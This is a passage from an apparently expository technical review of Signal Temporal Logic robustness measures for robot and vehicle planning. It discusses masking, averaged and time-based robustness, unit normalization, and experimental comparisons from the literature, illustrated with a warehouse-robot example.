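For example, suppose a predicate has the values {1, 1, 1, 1, 1} on one trajectory and {1, 10, 10, 10, 10} on another. Both score 1 under "always", although the second is close to a violation only once.

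### Plans that tie for the best score

Maximizing robustness doesn't fully overcome locality. The maximizer raises the critical value until another value becomes critical, then raises that one, and so on. This stops when the critical value can't go any higher, and the rest of the plan can then be anything that doesn't lower the score.

Suppose the warehouse robot starts 0.10 m from the zone's edge. No plan can change the starting position, so no plan can score above 0.10. Every plan that keeps at least 0.10 m from the zone and gets at least 0.10 m into the bay is optimal, whether it later passes the people in the zone at 0.11 m or at 2 m.

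*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), by the same three researchers, reports an example in which a simulated robot had to stay in its starting region for five steps, visit one region between steps 6 and 10 and another between steps 11 and 15, and avoid an obstacle throughout. Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, found two trajectories that both had the highest possible robustness of 1.

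Masking also affects testing, where engineers minimize robustness to find a system's worst failures. In the continuous-time paper, Mehdipour and colleagues tested a model of an automatic transmission against the rule that engine speed stay below 4000 rpm and vehicle speed below 100 for 30 seconds. In the run with the lowest robustness, both speeds exceeded their limits, and the vehicle stayed over its limit from second 20 onwards. Only the engine speed affected the score, partly because its excess, measured in rpm, was a larger number.

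### How "eventually" rewards one deep sample

Suppose the warehouse robot is 3.1 m from the centre of the bay, which has a radius of 1 m. In one plan it drives straight across the bay at its top speed of 1.5 m/s. In another it stops half a metre from the centre and stays there. The goal predicate then has these values:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive across | −2.1 | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
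| Stop and stay | −2.1 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The formula ◇[0,4] goal gives the first plan 0.9 and the second 0.5, so a maximizer prefers the robot that drives through without stopping. If the robot has to unload, its owners want the other plan. They can ask for it with ◇[0,2] □[0,2] goal, which requires the robot to be in the bay at some moment in the first two seconds and to stay for two more. Each possible arrival time gets the lowest of three consecutive values, and the score is the highest of these results:

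- Drive across: max{−2.1, −0.6, −1.9} = −0.6
- Stop and stay: max{−2.1, −0.6, 0.5} = 0.5

The nested formula ranks the plans correctly. The simpler formula allows the robot to stay, and a robot that parked 0.1 m from the centre would also score 0.9. But staying doesn't raise the score, so any small saving in energy or time is enough to make leaving the preferred plan.

Published experiments show the same behaviour. In the task that Mehdipour and colleagues gave to Gurobi, the robot on the optimal trajectory was at its deepest point in each of the two regions for a single step, the last one that the formula allowed. In a second task with different regions, a gradient solver maximized a smoothed robustness, and the resulting trajectory visited each target for one step.

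The effect can also hide a difference between two finished trajectories. In the continuous-time paper, Mehdipour and colleagues compare two systems whose output must exceed 1.2 at some moment. Both outputs peak at 1.5, so both have a robustness of 0.3. But one is a spike so short that sampling below 15 Hz would miss it, while the other stays above 1.2 for much longer.

### Progress that leaves the score unchanged

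Masking also makes good plans harder to find. Suppose a learning algorithm starts with a plan that fails two parts of an "and", each with a score of −1. It tries random changes to the controller and keeps only those that raise the total score. A change that lifts one part to −0.5 and leaves the other at −1 doesn't alter the total, so the algorithm discards it. If M parts are tied and each random change is equally likely to help or harm each part, independently of the rest, only one change in 2^M raises the score, or one in 32 for five parts.

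The solver may also stop where no small change can raise the critical value, even though it could still improve other parts a good deal. In the extreme case of the overloaded warehouse robot, the missed deadline fixed the score at −1, which masked a safety value of −0.8.

Varnai and Dimarogonas define a property that a scoring rule needs if it is to avoid this problem. A rule A for "and" is shadow-lifting if, whenever all M parts have the same nonzero score, raising any one of them raises the result:

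∂A/∂ρᵢ > 0 at ρ₁ = … = ρ_M ≠ 0.

The minimum fails this test. A rule for combining M parts passes if it is idempotent, does not depend on the order of the parts, and is smooth at points where all the parts are equal. Because the rule is idempotent, raising every part by a small ε from such a point raises the result by ε. By symmetry each part contributes an equal share, so each derivative there is exactly 1/M.

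A rule for scoring "and" cannot be both shadow-lifting and idempotent if it also lets one regroup the parts freely. With free regrouping, idempotence would reduce both {1, 1, 1+ε} and {1, 1+ε, 1+ε} to {1, 1+ε} and give them the same score, but shadow-lifting requires the second set to score higher. A shadow-lifting, idempotent rule can therefore give "a and (b and c)" a different score from "(a and b) and c", so the result depends on how the engineer bracketed the formula.

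### When the critical moment is in the past

In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans a trajectory from the current state, carries out its first step and plans again. The formula covers the whole mission, so the score of each new plan includes the part the robot has already completed.

Suppose the warehouse robot replans at second 3, just after passing the zone with 0.30 m to spare. One continuation takes it 0.50 m into the bay and another only 0.35 m. Both score 0.30 for the whole mission because the robot has already passed the critical point.

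Ilyes and colleagues propose a score they call robustness-to-go. It uses the ordinary rules for "and", "until" and the other operators, but changes the value of each predicate. If t̂ is the time of planning, then a predicate g(x) > 0 has at time t the value

- g(x(t)) if t is after t̂;
- +∞ if t is at or before t̂ and the predicate held then;
- −∞ if t is at or before t̂ and the predicate failed then.

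A minimum is never +∞ when one of its terms is finite, so past successes no longer cap the score. Past failures still count. If the robot has already entered the zone, "always safe" is −∞ whatever the robot does next. Ilyes and colleagues prove that robustness-to-go is positive exactly when the trajectory satisfies the formula. For the warehouse robot at second 3, the two continuations have a robustness-to-go of 0.50 and 0.35, provided each stays at least that far from the zone.

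The controller can compute this without storing the past. Formula progression, a technique from older planning research, rewrites the formula after each observation to cover only what remains. After second 3, the warehouse formula becomes □[0,1] safe ∧ ◇[0,1] goal, which applies from second 4. If the robot had already been in the bay, the goal part would have become "true" and dropped out. Ilyes and colleagues prove that the ordinary robustness of the rewritten formula equals the robustness-to-go of the original, so the controller can use existing software, with one fewer sample to evaluate at every step.

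In the paper's main example, a robot starts in a gap between two obstacles, which caps every plan's robustness at 0.1. The robot must avoid the obstacles and a person for 20 seconds and be at a goal at some moment in the last five. When the planner maximized ordinary robustness, its path came within 0.13 m of the person, compared with 0.79 m when it maximized robustness-to-go.

They then ran 50 simulations of each of two tasks. In one, the robot had to stay for 20 seconds inside a circle that moved randomly at every planning step. The other was the task with the gap and the person, who also moved randomly at every planning step. The planner generates and compares candidate plans without using gradients, so the results concern ties between plans rather than the difficulty of following a gradient that jumps. The comparison included arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness, which averages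 over all moments.

| Task | Score maximized | Successful runs | Mean ρ of successful runs | Mean path length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the circle | Exact robustness | 80% | 0.238 | 5.1 |
| Stay in the circle | Robustness-to-go | 96% | 0.354 | 5.7 |
| Stay in the circle | AGM | 98% | 0.369 | 6.9 |
| Reach the goal | Exact robustness | 68% | 0.077 | 6.0 |
| Reach the goal | Robustness-to-go | 74% | 0.069 | 7.2 |
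| Reach the goal | AGM | 72% | 0.046 | 7.6 |

On the first task, the robot began near the edge of the circle. This early closeness to the edge capped the ordinary robustness score, and in a run with a stationary circle, the robot drifted away from the centre again. With the other two scores, it stayed near the centre. The difference of eight successful runs out of 50 would be unusual by chance.

The evidence from the second task is much weaker. The difference between 68% and 74% is three runs. The mean closest distance to the person was 0.24 m with ordinary robustness and 0.27 m with robustness-to-go, each with a standard deviation of about 0.25 m. So the gap between 0.13 m and 0.79 m shows what can happen at one planning step, but it mostly disappeared once the person moved and the robot replanned.

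Robustness-to-go also produced a new behaviour, in which the robot left the goal region once it had touched it instead of going deeper or staying. Ilyes and colleagues defend this by arguing that no disturbance can undo a past visit, so effort spent on making that visit more robust is wasted. That seems right if the robot only had to visit the region, but if it was supposed to stay, the formula has to include staying.

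The new score is still a minimum over the future. If the robot must later go through a doorway with 0.1 m of clearance, every plan scores at most 0.1 until the robot is through, so the score does not reward keeping far from people on the way.

### Averaging over all the moments

Another response to locality is to let every moment contribute. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) replaces the minimum in "always" with the average of the values in the window. For "until", it takes the mean of the second condition's value at a given moment and the first condition's average up to that moment. "And", "or" and "eventually" keep their minima and maxima. A simplified version also removes the maximum from "eventually" by fixing in advance the moment at which each "eventually" must come true.

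The average was chosen mostly for speed. Because an average is linear, the planning problem for a linear system and a formula without "or" becomes a convex quadratic program, which is much faster to solve than a mixed-integer problem.

But a positive average doesn't imply that every value is positive, as Lindemann and Dimarogonas point out. In the warehouse task, suppose the robot drives in a straight line to the centre of the bay, in five equal steps. Its safe values are 2.0, 0.8, −0.4, −0.4, 0.8 and 2.0, which average 0.80, and it ends with a goal value of 1.0. The detour that avoids the zone has an average safe value of 1.13 but a goal value of only 0.50. The "and" takes the smaller number in each case, so the score is 0.80 for driving through the people's zone and 0.50 for going around it. The high safe values at the start and end of the straight route offset the violation in the middle.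 Lindemann and Dimarogonas prevent this by adding constraints that enforce the formula, and they use the average only to choose among the plans that remain.

AGM robustness averages without losing the sign. Mehdipour and colleagues first scale every signal to lie between −1 and 1 and give the predicate "s is at least π" the value η = (s − π)/2. For N values η₁, …, η_N, the score then depends on whether the operator is satisfied:

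| Operator | Score if satisfied | Score if violated |
|---|---|---|
| "always", "and" | ((1+η₁)·…·(1+η_N))^(1/N) − 1 | (min{η₁, 0} + … + min{η_N, 0})/N |
| "eventually", "or" | (max{η₁, 0} + … + max{η_N, 0})/N | 1 − ((1−η₁)·…·(1−η_N))^(1/N) |

A violated "always" averages only the nonpositive values, so good moments can't compensate for bad ones. A nonzero score has the same sign as the exact robustness. Mehdipour and colleagues explain the choice of means in the continuous-time paper, where integrals replace the sums and products. A geometric mean falls when the values are uneven, which suits "always", since one moment near violation threatens the whole formula. An arithmetic mean rises with each good moment, which suits "eventually".

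On the task where the gradient solver had spent one step in each target with smoothed robustness, it spent two steps in the first target and three in the second with AGM.

Mehdipour and colleagues also tested whether maximizing AGM helps under disturbance. A simulated robot had to visit one region between steps 1 and 5 and another between steps 6 and 10. They generated one plan by maximizing smoothed robustness and another by maximizing AGM. Both plans reached the centre of each region, but the first stayed there for only one step, while the AGM plan spent two steps in one region and three in the other. They then added random noise to the control inputs and ran 100 simulations at several noise levels. The first plan failed in 58% of cases and the AGM plan in 41%.

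Extra time in the region helps because if noise pushes one sample out, another may still be inside. But the formula contains no "always" and the scene has no obstacle, so the test covers only requirements that benefit from this extra time. It does not show whether averaging makes a robot less likely to hit something.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2025), in *Generalized Mean Robustness for Signal Temporal Logic*, fold many of these scores into one family with adjustable parameters, built on power means. The power mean of m positive values with exponent p is

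((a₁^p + … + aₘ^p)/m)^(1/p).

The generalized mean of {1, 10, 10, 10, 10} is 8.2 at p = 1, about 3.6 at p = −1 and about 1.17 at p = −10, and it approaches the minimum, 1, as p falls further. The parameter p therefore controls how conservative the score is, and Mehdipour and colleagues suggest choosing it according to the desired performance. Damera and colleagues tested this family of scores and showed that a trajectory can score high with almost no true margin.

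### What averaging rewards

The AGM paper claims that a perturbation of up to the AGM score η can't change whether the trajectory satisfies the formula. This is true for a single "eventually" over a predicate, because the average of the positive values never exceeds the largest one, but it is false for "always". For example, the values {0.001, 1, 1, 1, 1} have an AGM score of (1.001 · 2⁴)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.74, yet lowering the first value by slightly more than 0.001 violates the formula. A trajectory that stays at 0.5 scores only 0.5. An AGM maximizer would therefore choose the first trajectory, even though the second has a margin 500 times larger.

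Ilyes and colleagues observed this tendency in their simulations. With AGM, the robot steered much closer to the walls at the start of the task with the gap, and its successful runs had a mean exact robustness of 0.046, the lowest of the three scores. It also kept farther from the person, at 0.40 m on average, so averaging shifted risk from the person to the walls.

The same example shows that AGM is discontinuous. If the first value falls from 0.001 to −0.001, the score drops from 0.74 to −0.0002. As a solver moves that value toward zero from the satisfied side, the score gives almost no indication of the coming drop.

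With "eventually", the average rewards arriving early and staying long. Mehdipour and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it is one for the robot that has to unload. In the bay example, AGM's average, computed in metres without the scaling, is 0.18 for the plan that drives across and 0.30 for the plan that stays. But the average also rewards staying when a robot only has to scan a shelf or pass a checkpoint, where the extra time is wasted. In a simulation from the continuous-time paper, one robot had to visit a region at some moment between seconds 5 and 15. It entered at 8.05 seconds and stayed in the centre until second 15. Another robot, whose window ran from second 25 to second 35, entered at 26.35 seconds and also stayed until the window closed.

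The average also doesn't guarantee an uninterrupted stay in the goal. Three separate visits of one sample each can score as much as three samples in a row. If the task requires an uninterrupted stay, the formula has to include that requirement, as in ◇[0,2] □[0,2] goal, and exact robustness then handles it correctly.

### A comparison on a learning task

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested whether shadow-lifting helps a learning algorithm. Their own rule for "and" lies between the minimum and an average. Let m be the lowest of the scores ρ₁, …, ρ_M, and let rᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/|m| be the relative gap between ρᵢ and m.

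- If m > 0, the result is the weighted average of the scores, with weights e^(−νrᵢ).
- If m < 0, the rule first replaces each score with m·e^(−rᵢ), which is always negative, and then averages with the same weights.
- If m = 0, the result is 0.

A larger ν brings the rule closer to the minimum. With ν = 3, the value used in the tests, {1, 1, 1, 1, 1} scores 1. Raising the last four values to 1.5 increases the score to 1.24, but raising them to 2 gives only 1.17, and raising them to 10 gives 1.00. This rule therefore also gives {1, 1, 1, 1, 1} and {1, 10, 10, 10, 10} practically the same score, and the score can fall when a part improves. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that such falls are unavoidable for any rule with all the properties they ask for, including soundness, shadow-lifting, weak smoothness and scale invariance.

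In the test, a simulated robot with a top speed of 1 started midway between two small circular regions and had to visit both of them again and again, at least once in every four-second window. The algorithm also tried to save energy. It could settle on either of two patterns of movement, but one of them required a trip of length 1.11 in a single second, which the robot couldn't manage. The algorithm improves a controller by trying random variations of it. In some runs a feedback controller guided the search by pushing the robot towards the regions at suitable times. There were 25 runs for each combination of score and guidance, and these are the shares that ended in a feasible solution:

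| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact robustness | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas's rule | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Exact robustness did best without guidance, though it should have done worst if masking were the main obstacle. Its lead over the new rule was six runs and might be chance, but AGM's shortfall is too large to be chance, especially with weak guidance, where AGM succeeded in 7 of 25 runs. Varnai and Dimarogonas suggest that the algorithm handles AGM's jumps poorly, and that AGM rewards large improvements in single parts too much, which draws the search to the infeasible pattern. Their new rule rewards small improvements more than very large ones, so the parts tend to rise together.

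Masking did slow the search, since the new rule led to a satisfying controller 20–25% sooner than exact robustness did. But in the transmission test by Mehdipour and colleagues, finding a first violation took 35 evaluations on average with exact robustness and 56 with the averaged score. Each result comes from a single task, so they don't settle which score makes a search faster, but they do show that replacing the minimum can make a search slower.

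### Why the worst moment still matters

Ilyes and colleagues, who tried to fix one effect of locality, still consider the minimum a reasonable objective for a plan that a robot makes once and then executes, because strengthening the most critical point makes the entire trajectory more robust. For a safety rule, the minimum matches what people care about. A robot that hits someone at second 3 has failed, however far it stays from people the rest of the time.

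The minimum also gives the score its guarantee against any disturbance smaller than ρ. The trajectories {1, 1, 1, 1, 1} and {1, 10, 10, 10, 10} both withstand any disturbance smaller than 1, and a disturbance slightly larger than 1 can break either of them. If the score is meant to measure what the worst disturbance of a given size can do, both trajectories should get the same score.

Two trajectories with the same robustness can have different chances of failure if disturbances are random. Suppose each value is subject to an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 1 then becomes negative with a probability of about 2.3%. The trajectory {1, 10, 10, 10, 10} has one value this low and fails about 2.3% of the time, while {1, 1, 1, 1, 1} has five and fails about 11% of the time. Exact robustness is 1 for both, so it doesn't reflect this difference.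 An average reflects it only roughly, because it also rises when values that were already safe increase.

A designer can keep the guarantee by requiring a minimum exact robustness, then use an average to choose among the plans that meet it. In MPC, the constraint should apply only to the future, because after one near miss below the required margin, no plan for the whole mission could satisfy it. Ilyes and colleagues suggest combining AGM with formula progression in future research.

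## How units, dynamics and timing change the meaning of a margin

A required minimum score of 0.3 protects a plan only if 0.3 is a large enough margin in the quantity the score measures. Each predicate value has its own unit, but the min operation in robustness compares the values without regard to units. Two formulas can therefore be true on the same trajectories and still have different robustness-optimal controllers.

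### Metres and kilometres per hour

Suppose the warehouse robot must keep a minimum distance from a shelf and stay below a speed limit. It has two plans, one with more clearance and one with a lower speed.

| Plan | Distance margin | Speed margin | Score with speed in m/s | Score with speed in km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.5 m | 0.3 m/s = 1.08 km/h | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 0.4 m | 0.45 m/s = 1.62 km/h | 0.4 | 0.4 |

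With speed in metres per second, the wide plan's critical value is its speed margin, and the maximizer picks the slow plan. Converting speed to kilometres per hour raises that margin to 1.08, so the wide plan's distance margin becomes critical and the maximizer picks the wide plan. The soundness theorem holds in both cases because changing the unit doesn't change the sign of any margin.

*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) notes that a score which compares different physical units has no direct physical interpretation, and that the paper's own logic inherits this limitation from STL. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) calls this the scale problem and describes it as widely recognized among researchers who search for failures. The scale problem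 contributed to the masking in the transmission test, where the excess engine speed, in rpm, was the larger number.

### Squared distances

The form of the predicate function also affects the margin. To keep a robot at least r = 0.5 m from a person, an engineer can use d − r or d² − r², where d is the distance. Both are nonnegative for the same distances, and the squared version is practical because its gradient exists everywhere. But d² − r² equals (d − r)(d + r), so it multiplies the true margin by d + r. At d = 0.6 m the two functions give 0.10 and 0.11, but at d = 2 m they give 1.5 and 3.75.

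This can change the plan. Suppose the robot must pass between a person and a wall that are 3 m apart, staying at least 0.5 m from each. With plain distances, the best path runs down the middle and has a margin of 1 m on each side. If the engineer squares the distances for the person but not for the wall, the score is highest where d² − 0.25 = 2.5 − d, with d the distance to the person, which gives d ≈ 1.23 m. The robot now passes closer to the person than to the wall. Its score is 1.27, although a shift of just over 0.73 m towards the person would violate the formula.

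The guarantee about nearby trajectories assumed that predicates are signed distances. It extends to other predicates if we know how fast they can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the state by a distance δ never changes the function's value by more than Lδ. Suppose a trajectory has robustness ρ > 0 and L is a Lipschitz constant for every predicate in the formula. If every sample deviates by less than ρ/L, every predicate value changes by less than ρ. Minima, maxima and changes of sign never enlarge the largest change among their inputs, so the robustness also changes by less than ρ. It therefore stays positive, and the trajectory still satisfies the formula.

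The slope of d² − r² is 2d, which grows without limit, so the function has a Lipschitz constant only within a bounded area. Between the person and the wall, d is at most 3, which gives L = 6. Dividing the score of 1.27 by L gives a guaranteed tolerance of 0.21 m, which is valid but very cautious, since the true tolerance is 0.73 m.

One could also divide each predicate by its own Lipschitz constant before taking the minimum. The score is then a tolerance in metres, but maximizing it doesn't give the best path. In the example, the optimum moves to d ≈ 1.92, where the robot's margin at the wall is only 0.58 m. The best fix here is to use d − r, or to convert the squared value back with √(h + r²) − r.

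The correction also doesn't determine how to compare metres with metres per second. If the state includes both position and speed, the distance between two states depends on how many metres per second count as much as one metre.

### What normalization leaves to the designer

The usual remedy for mixed units is to divide each margin by the range of its quantity, which Mehdipour and colleagues consider essential in practice. In their example, a robot's position must exceed 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and its battery level must exceed 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. At position 6, the unnormalized score is 1 for every whole-number battery level from 31 to 100. Dividing by the ranges gives a position margin of 0.1 and a battery margin between 0.01 and 0.7, so the battery margin determines the score when the battery level is below 40.

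This makes one unit of position worth ten points of battery charge. That ratio may be reasonable, but it comes from the length of the track rather than the task. If the owners extended the track to 20, one unit of position would be worth five points, and a robot doing the same job might choose a different plan.

The range used to scale a score can also mislead readers. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) uses a rule that is satisfied if a vehicle's speed stays below 50 for 10 seconds or its engine exceeds 2700 rpm within 30 seconds. On a run with a top speed of 5 and at most 1000 rpm, the two parts score 45 and −1700, and the "or" takes the larger value, 45. Dividing by 2100, the largest value either predicate can reach, gives about 0.02, which looks like a near violation. Dividing by 50, the largest value of the speed predicate, gives 0.9.

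Scaling a predicate's score to cover every conceivable case can make its typical values very small. Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, examined an earlier score for the predicate "the two cars share a lane". Its normalization constant had to allow for cars that are very far apart sideways, which rarely happens, so most scores were close to zero. Over 1,000 data points, the scores spanned only 0.47 out of a possible 2. A satisfied predicate whose values are always this small will often determine the robustness of an "and", whether or not it is close to failing.

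Some papers squash the values instead. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) compares the predicates x ≥ 10 and x ≥ 10,000,000 on signals that usually stay between −3 and 3. Both are practically always false, but their scores differ by orders of magnitude. Replacing each predicate value h with tanh(h), which lies between −1 and 1, makes the scores nearly equal. This helps a learning algorithm that is sensitive to outliers, which was the paper's purpose, but it doesn't change which trajectory maximizes exact robustness. Because tanh preserves order and sign, applying it to every predicate only changes the whole formula's score from ρ to tanh(ρ).

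Dividing each margin by the error the engineer expects in that quantity gives a better-founded scale. If the robot's position can be off by 0.2 m and its speed by 0.1 m/s, the wide plan's margins are 2.5 and 3 times the expected error, and the slow plan's are 2 and 4.5 times. The wide plan then scores higher whatever units are used. But the engineer has to know these errors and accept that the score treats a speeding violation and a collision as equally bad.

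### Distance and the ability to avoid a violation

Even when every predicate is in metres, the same margin can mean different things. A car 10 m behind a stopped car has a distance margin of 10 m whether it is moving at 5 m/s or 30 m/s. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it needs 1.6 m to stop from 5 m/s but 56 m from 30 m/s, so at the higher speed it can't avoid a crash without leaving the lane.

Two plans that reach the end of the planning horizon 10 m behind the stopped car, and are never closer before that, score the same even if one of them ends at 30 m/s. A prediction of the faster plan that extended far enough would include the crash and get a negative score.

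One repair is to put the dynamics into the predicate by subtracting the stopping distance from the gap. The two situations then score 8.4 and −46. This works when a simple formula describes what the system can do, as it does for braking in a straight line. For predicates such as "shares a lane", Lin and colleagues propose a general method that they call model predictive robustness. It works as follows:

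1. Check whether the predicate is true or false now.
2. Sample possible futures for the car. In their experiments there are 1,000 of them, each 1.5 seconds long. The algorithm draws random final speeds and sideways positions, connects them to the present state with smooth curves and discards those that the car can't drive. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths.
3. At each future moment, find the share of samples in which the predicate has the same truth value as now. The average of these shares over all moments is P.
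4. Rescale P to lie between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values of P in the data, and add a minus sign if the predicate is false now.

For the predicate "keeps a safe distance from the car ahead", P ranged from 0.196 to 1 when the predicate was true. A value of P = 0.6 therefore gives a score of (0.6 − 0.196)/(1 − 0.196) ≈ 0.50.

With the predicate "the gap is positive", the score in the stopped-car example is much lower at 30 m/s than at 5 m/s, as it should be. At 30 m/s, every future that stays in the lane closes the gap within about 0.35 seconds, even under full braking. At 5 m/s, the gap stays open for the full 1.5 seconds unless the car accelerates at more than about 2.2 m/s².

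The sampling is too slow to run in a moving car, where the other vehicles' future paths are also unknown. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from similar examples, to estimate the score from the present situation alone. Its inputs include speeds, distances to the lane edges and relative velocity. An estimate takes less than 5 milliseconds on average. If the estimate has the wrong sign, the method sets it to zero, so the approximation can't turn a violated predicate into a satisfied one.

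The new score still involves some arbitrary choices. It measures how many random manoeuvres preserve the predicate, although a driver may need only one good manoeuvre. It also depends on the horizon. If the stopped car is 60 m ahead and the speed is 30 m/s, no drivable future reaches it within 1.5 seconds, so "the gap is positive" gets the best possible P, even though the driver must start braking within about a tenth of a second. The rescaling also brings back the normalization problem. A rise of 0.1 in P adds 0.12 to the score for keeping a safe distance but changes the score for not braking abruptly by 0.31, because P has a narrower range there.

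### A planning test on recorded traffic

Lin and colleagues tested model predictive robustness in a planner that generates many candidate trajectories and picks the collision-free one with the lowest cost. The cost included a reward for robustness with respect to three German motorway rules on safe distance, unnecessary braking and the speed limit. They ran one version of the planner with model predictive robustness and another with the earlier, model-free score on 100 randomly selected scenarios from recorded traffic, and compared the planned trajectories with those of the human drivers.

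| Score used | Planned trajectories with higher robustness than the human's | Average increase in robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 53.95% | 48.08% |
| Model predictive | 88.23% | 51.84% |

Lin and colleagues judged each planner by the score it was maximizing, so their test does not establish their conclusion that the new score significantly outperforms the model-free one. The 88.23% is the share of planned trajectories that beat the human's in model predictive robustness, while the 53.95% is the share that did so in model-free robustness. Comparing the planners would require applying the same measure to both sets of trajectories, such as the number of rule violations. The result does show that a planner can raise the new score above the human level in most of these scenarios.

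Lin and colleagues also report that when the human driver followed the car ahead too closely, both planners braked to restore the distance, but the planner with the model-free score braked harder. They attribute this to the model-free score being less comprehensive. For example, the model-free score for the shared-lane predicate does not depend on relative velocity, which their analysis found significantly influences whether two cars remain in the same lane.

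### Margins in time

All the margins so far concern a trajectory's values at fixed times. Consider a signal that stays at +5 until t = 10 and at −5 afterwards, and the formula "always nonnegative on [0, 10]". Its robustness is 5, but if the signal runs 0.1 seconds early, it is at −5 for the last 0.1 seconds of the window and the robustness drops to −5. The distance inequality still holds, because at t = 9.95 the early signal differs from the planned one by 10.

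The warehouse robot's plan has a similar weakness. It scores 0.30, but the robot is in the bay only at second 5, the last moment the formula allows. If the robot runs half a second late, it is 0.17 m short of the bay at second 5 and misses the deadline.

If a robot's speed is limited, a margin in metres also guarantees a small margin in time. This robot's top speed is 1.5 m/s, so a delay of τ seconds puts it at most 1.5τ metres from its planned position. A margin of 0.30 m is therefore enough to tolerate any delay of less than 0.2 seconds. The signal that drops from +5 to −5 has no limit on how fast it can change, so its margin of 5 does not guarantee that it tolerates any delay.

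Donzé and Maler defined a separate score for this, called time robustness. For a predicate at time t, the score is how long its truth value stays the same after t, with a minus sign if the predicate is false. The usual minima and maxima then combine these scores. The result measures how early the trajectory may run, because a trajectory running τ early has at time t the value planned for t + τ. Counting backwards from t instead gives the tolerance to delay. The literature labels these two scores "left" and "right" inconsistently, so "early tolerance" and "delay tolerance" are safer terms. The signal above has an early tolerance of zero, and the warehouse plan has a delay tolerance of zero in whole time steps.

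Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2021) prove in *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* that time robustness is sound in the same sense as ρ, with a value of zero again inconclusive. They then design controllers that maximize it. Gradient methods don't work because time robustness takes only whole-number values, so the controllers are computed by mixed-integer programming, with variables that count how many consecutive steps each predicate holds.

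In one test, a simulated drone had to be above an altitude of 20 from step 20 to step 30 and below 10 from step 60 to step 70. The best plan, which the solver found in 0.34 seconds, kept the drone above 20 until step 53, so it could run up to 23 steps early and still satisfy the formula. In another test, two robots took turns watching an area and recharging. The maximum timing tolerance was 14 steps and took about 50 seconds to find, but a plan with a tolerance of exactly 5 steps took about 2 seconds. Engineers who know how much tolerance they need can therefore avoid most of the computation.

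A rule that must hold over the whole planning horizon can't have a positive early tolerance, because the plan contains no values after its end. For this reason, Rodionova and colleagues removed the drone's speed limit from the formula and imposed it as a hard constraint.

### Early and late at once

Maximizing one kind of time tolerance can eliminate the other. Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2023), in *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications*, had a simulated robot visit zone A between steps 10 and 14 and zone B between steps 19 and 23. They maximized three different scores:

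| Score maximized | Early tolerance (steps) | Delay tolerance (steps) | Combined tolerance (steps) | Solve time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early tolerance | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.95 |
| Delay tolerance | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4.78 |
| Combined tolerance | 6 | 4 | 4 | 12.36 |

The plan with the highest early tolerance reaches zone B at step 23, the last permitted step, and stays there. It can start 10 steps early, but a one-step delay makes it fail, so it is unsuitable for a robot that may run late.

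The combined score is the shorter of the times for which a predicate keeps its truth value before and after t. It also allows each predicate to shift by a different amount, which matters when several robots share a task. With the formula "p or q", p may run early while q runs late, and both can then be false when at least one must be true. Rodionova and colleagues give an example in which the early and delay tolerances are both 2 but the combined tolerance is only 1. In a simulation with two drones jointly watching an area, the best plan still works if one drone is 3 steps early and the other 3 steps late.

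Later work has mostly focused on making such planning faster. *Efficient STL Control Synthesis under Asynchronous Temporal Robustness Constraints* (2023) handles separate time shifts for different parts of a system and reports a more than tenfold speed-up over a naive approach. *Time-Robust Path Planning with Piece-Wise Linear Trajectory for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) plans paths made of straight segments so that the method scales to larger problems.

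Time robustness also has this masking problem, because it uses the same minimum. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) points out that once a trajectory violates one subtask, the score may not show whether it meets the next.

### Combining space and time

A plan needs margins in both space and time, and combining them again mixes units, here metres and seconds. Lin and Baras (2020), in *Optimization-based Motion Planning and Runtime Monitoring for Robotic Agent*, maximize a weighted sum of a space tolerance and a time tolerance, with the formula as a constraint. In their simulations, the robot passed through the centre of each target region and slowed down there, as intended. But the designer has to choose the weights, and a long stay in the target can offset a narrow gap at an obstacle. The two planning problems took the solver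 almost three hours each.

*Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) combines space and time robustness by averaging. In its motivating example, an airbag must operate within 10 ms of heavy braking. Ordinary STL doesn't distinguish an airbag that operates after 1 ms from one that takes 9.99 ms. The paper's averaged "eventually" operator tracks the best margin reached so far and averages it over the window, which gives 0.9 for the fast airbag and 0.001 for the slow one.

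This average also implicitly trades speed margin against time margin. For the requirement that a car reach 80 km/h within 10 seconds, a car that jumps to 81 km/h after 1 second and stays there scores 0.9. A car that jumps to 100 km/h after 9.5 seconds scores 1.0, although a delay of just over half a second would make it miss the deadline.

Donzé and Maler's theory offers a way to avoid setting an exchange rate between metres and seconds. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* calls this method space-time robustness. The designer first tightens every predicate from h ≥ 0 to h ≥ c, with c in that predicate's own unit, and then computes the time robustness of the tightened formula. If the formula has no negation and its predicates are signed distances, a time robustness of θ with c = 0.2 m means that the trajectory can shift in time by up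 to θ and then deviate by any amount less than 0.2 m without violating the original formula. The designer still has to decide how many metres of margin are enough.

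## How disturbances and model error use up the margin

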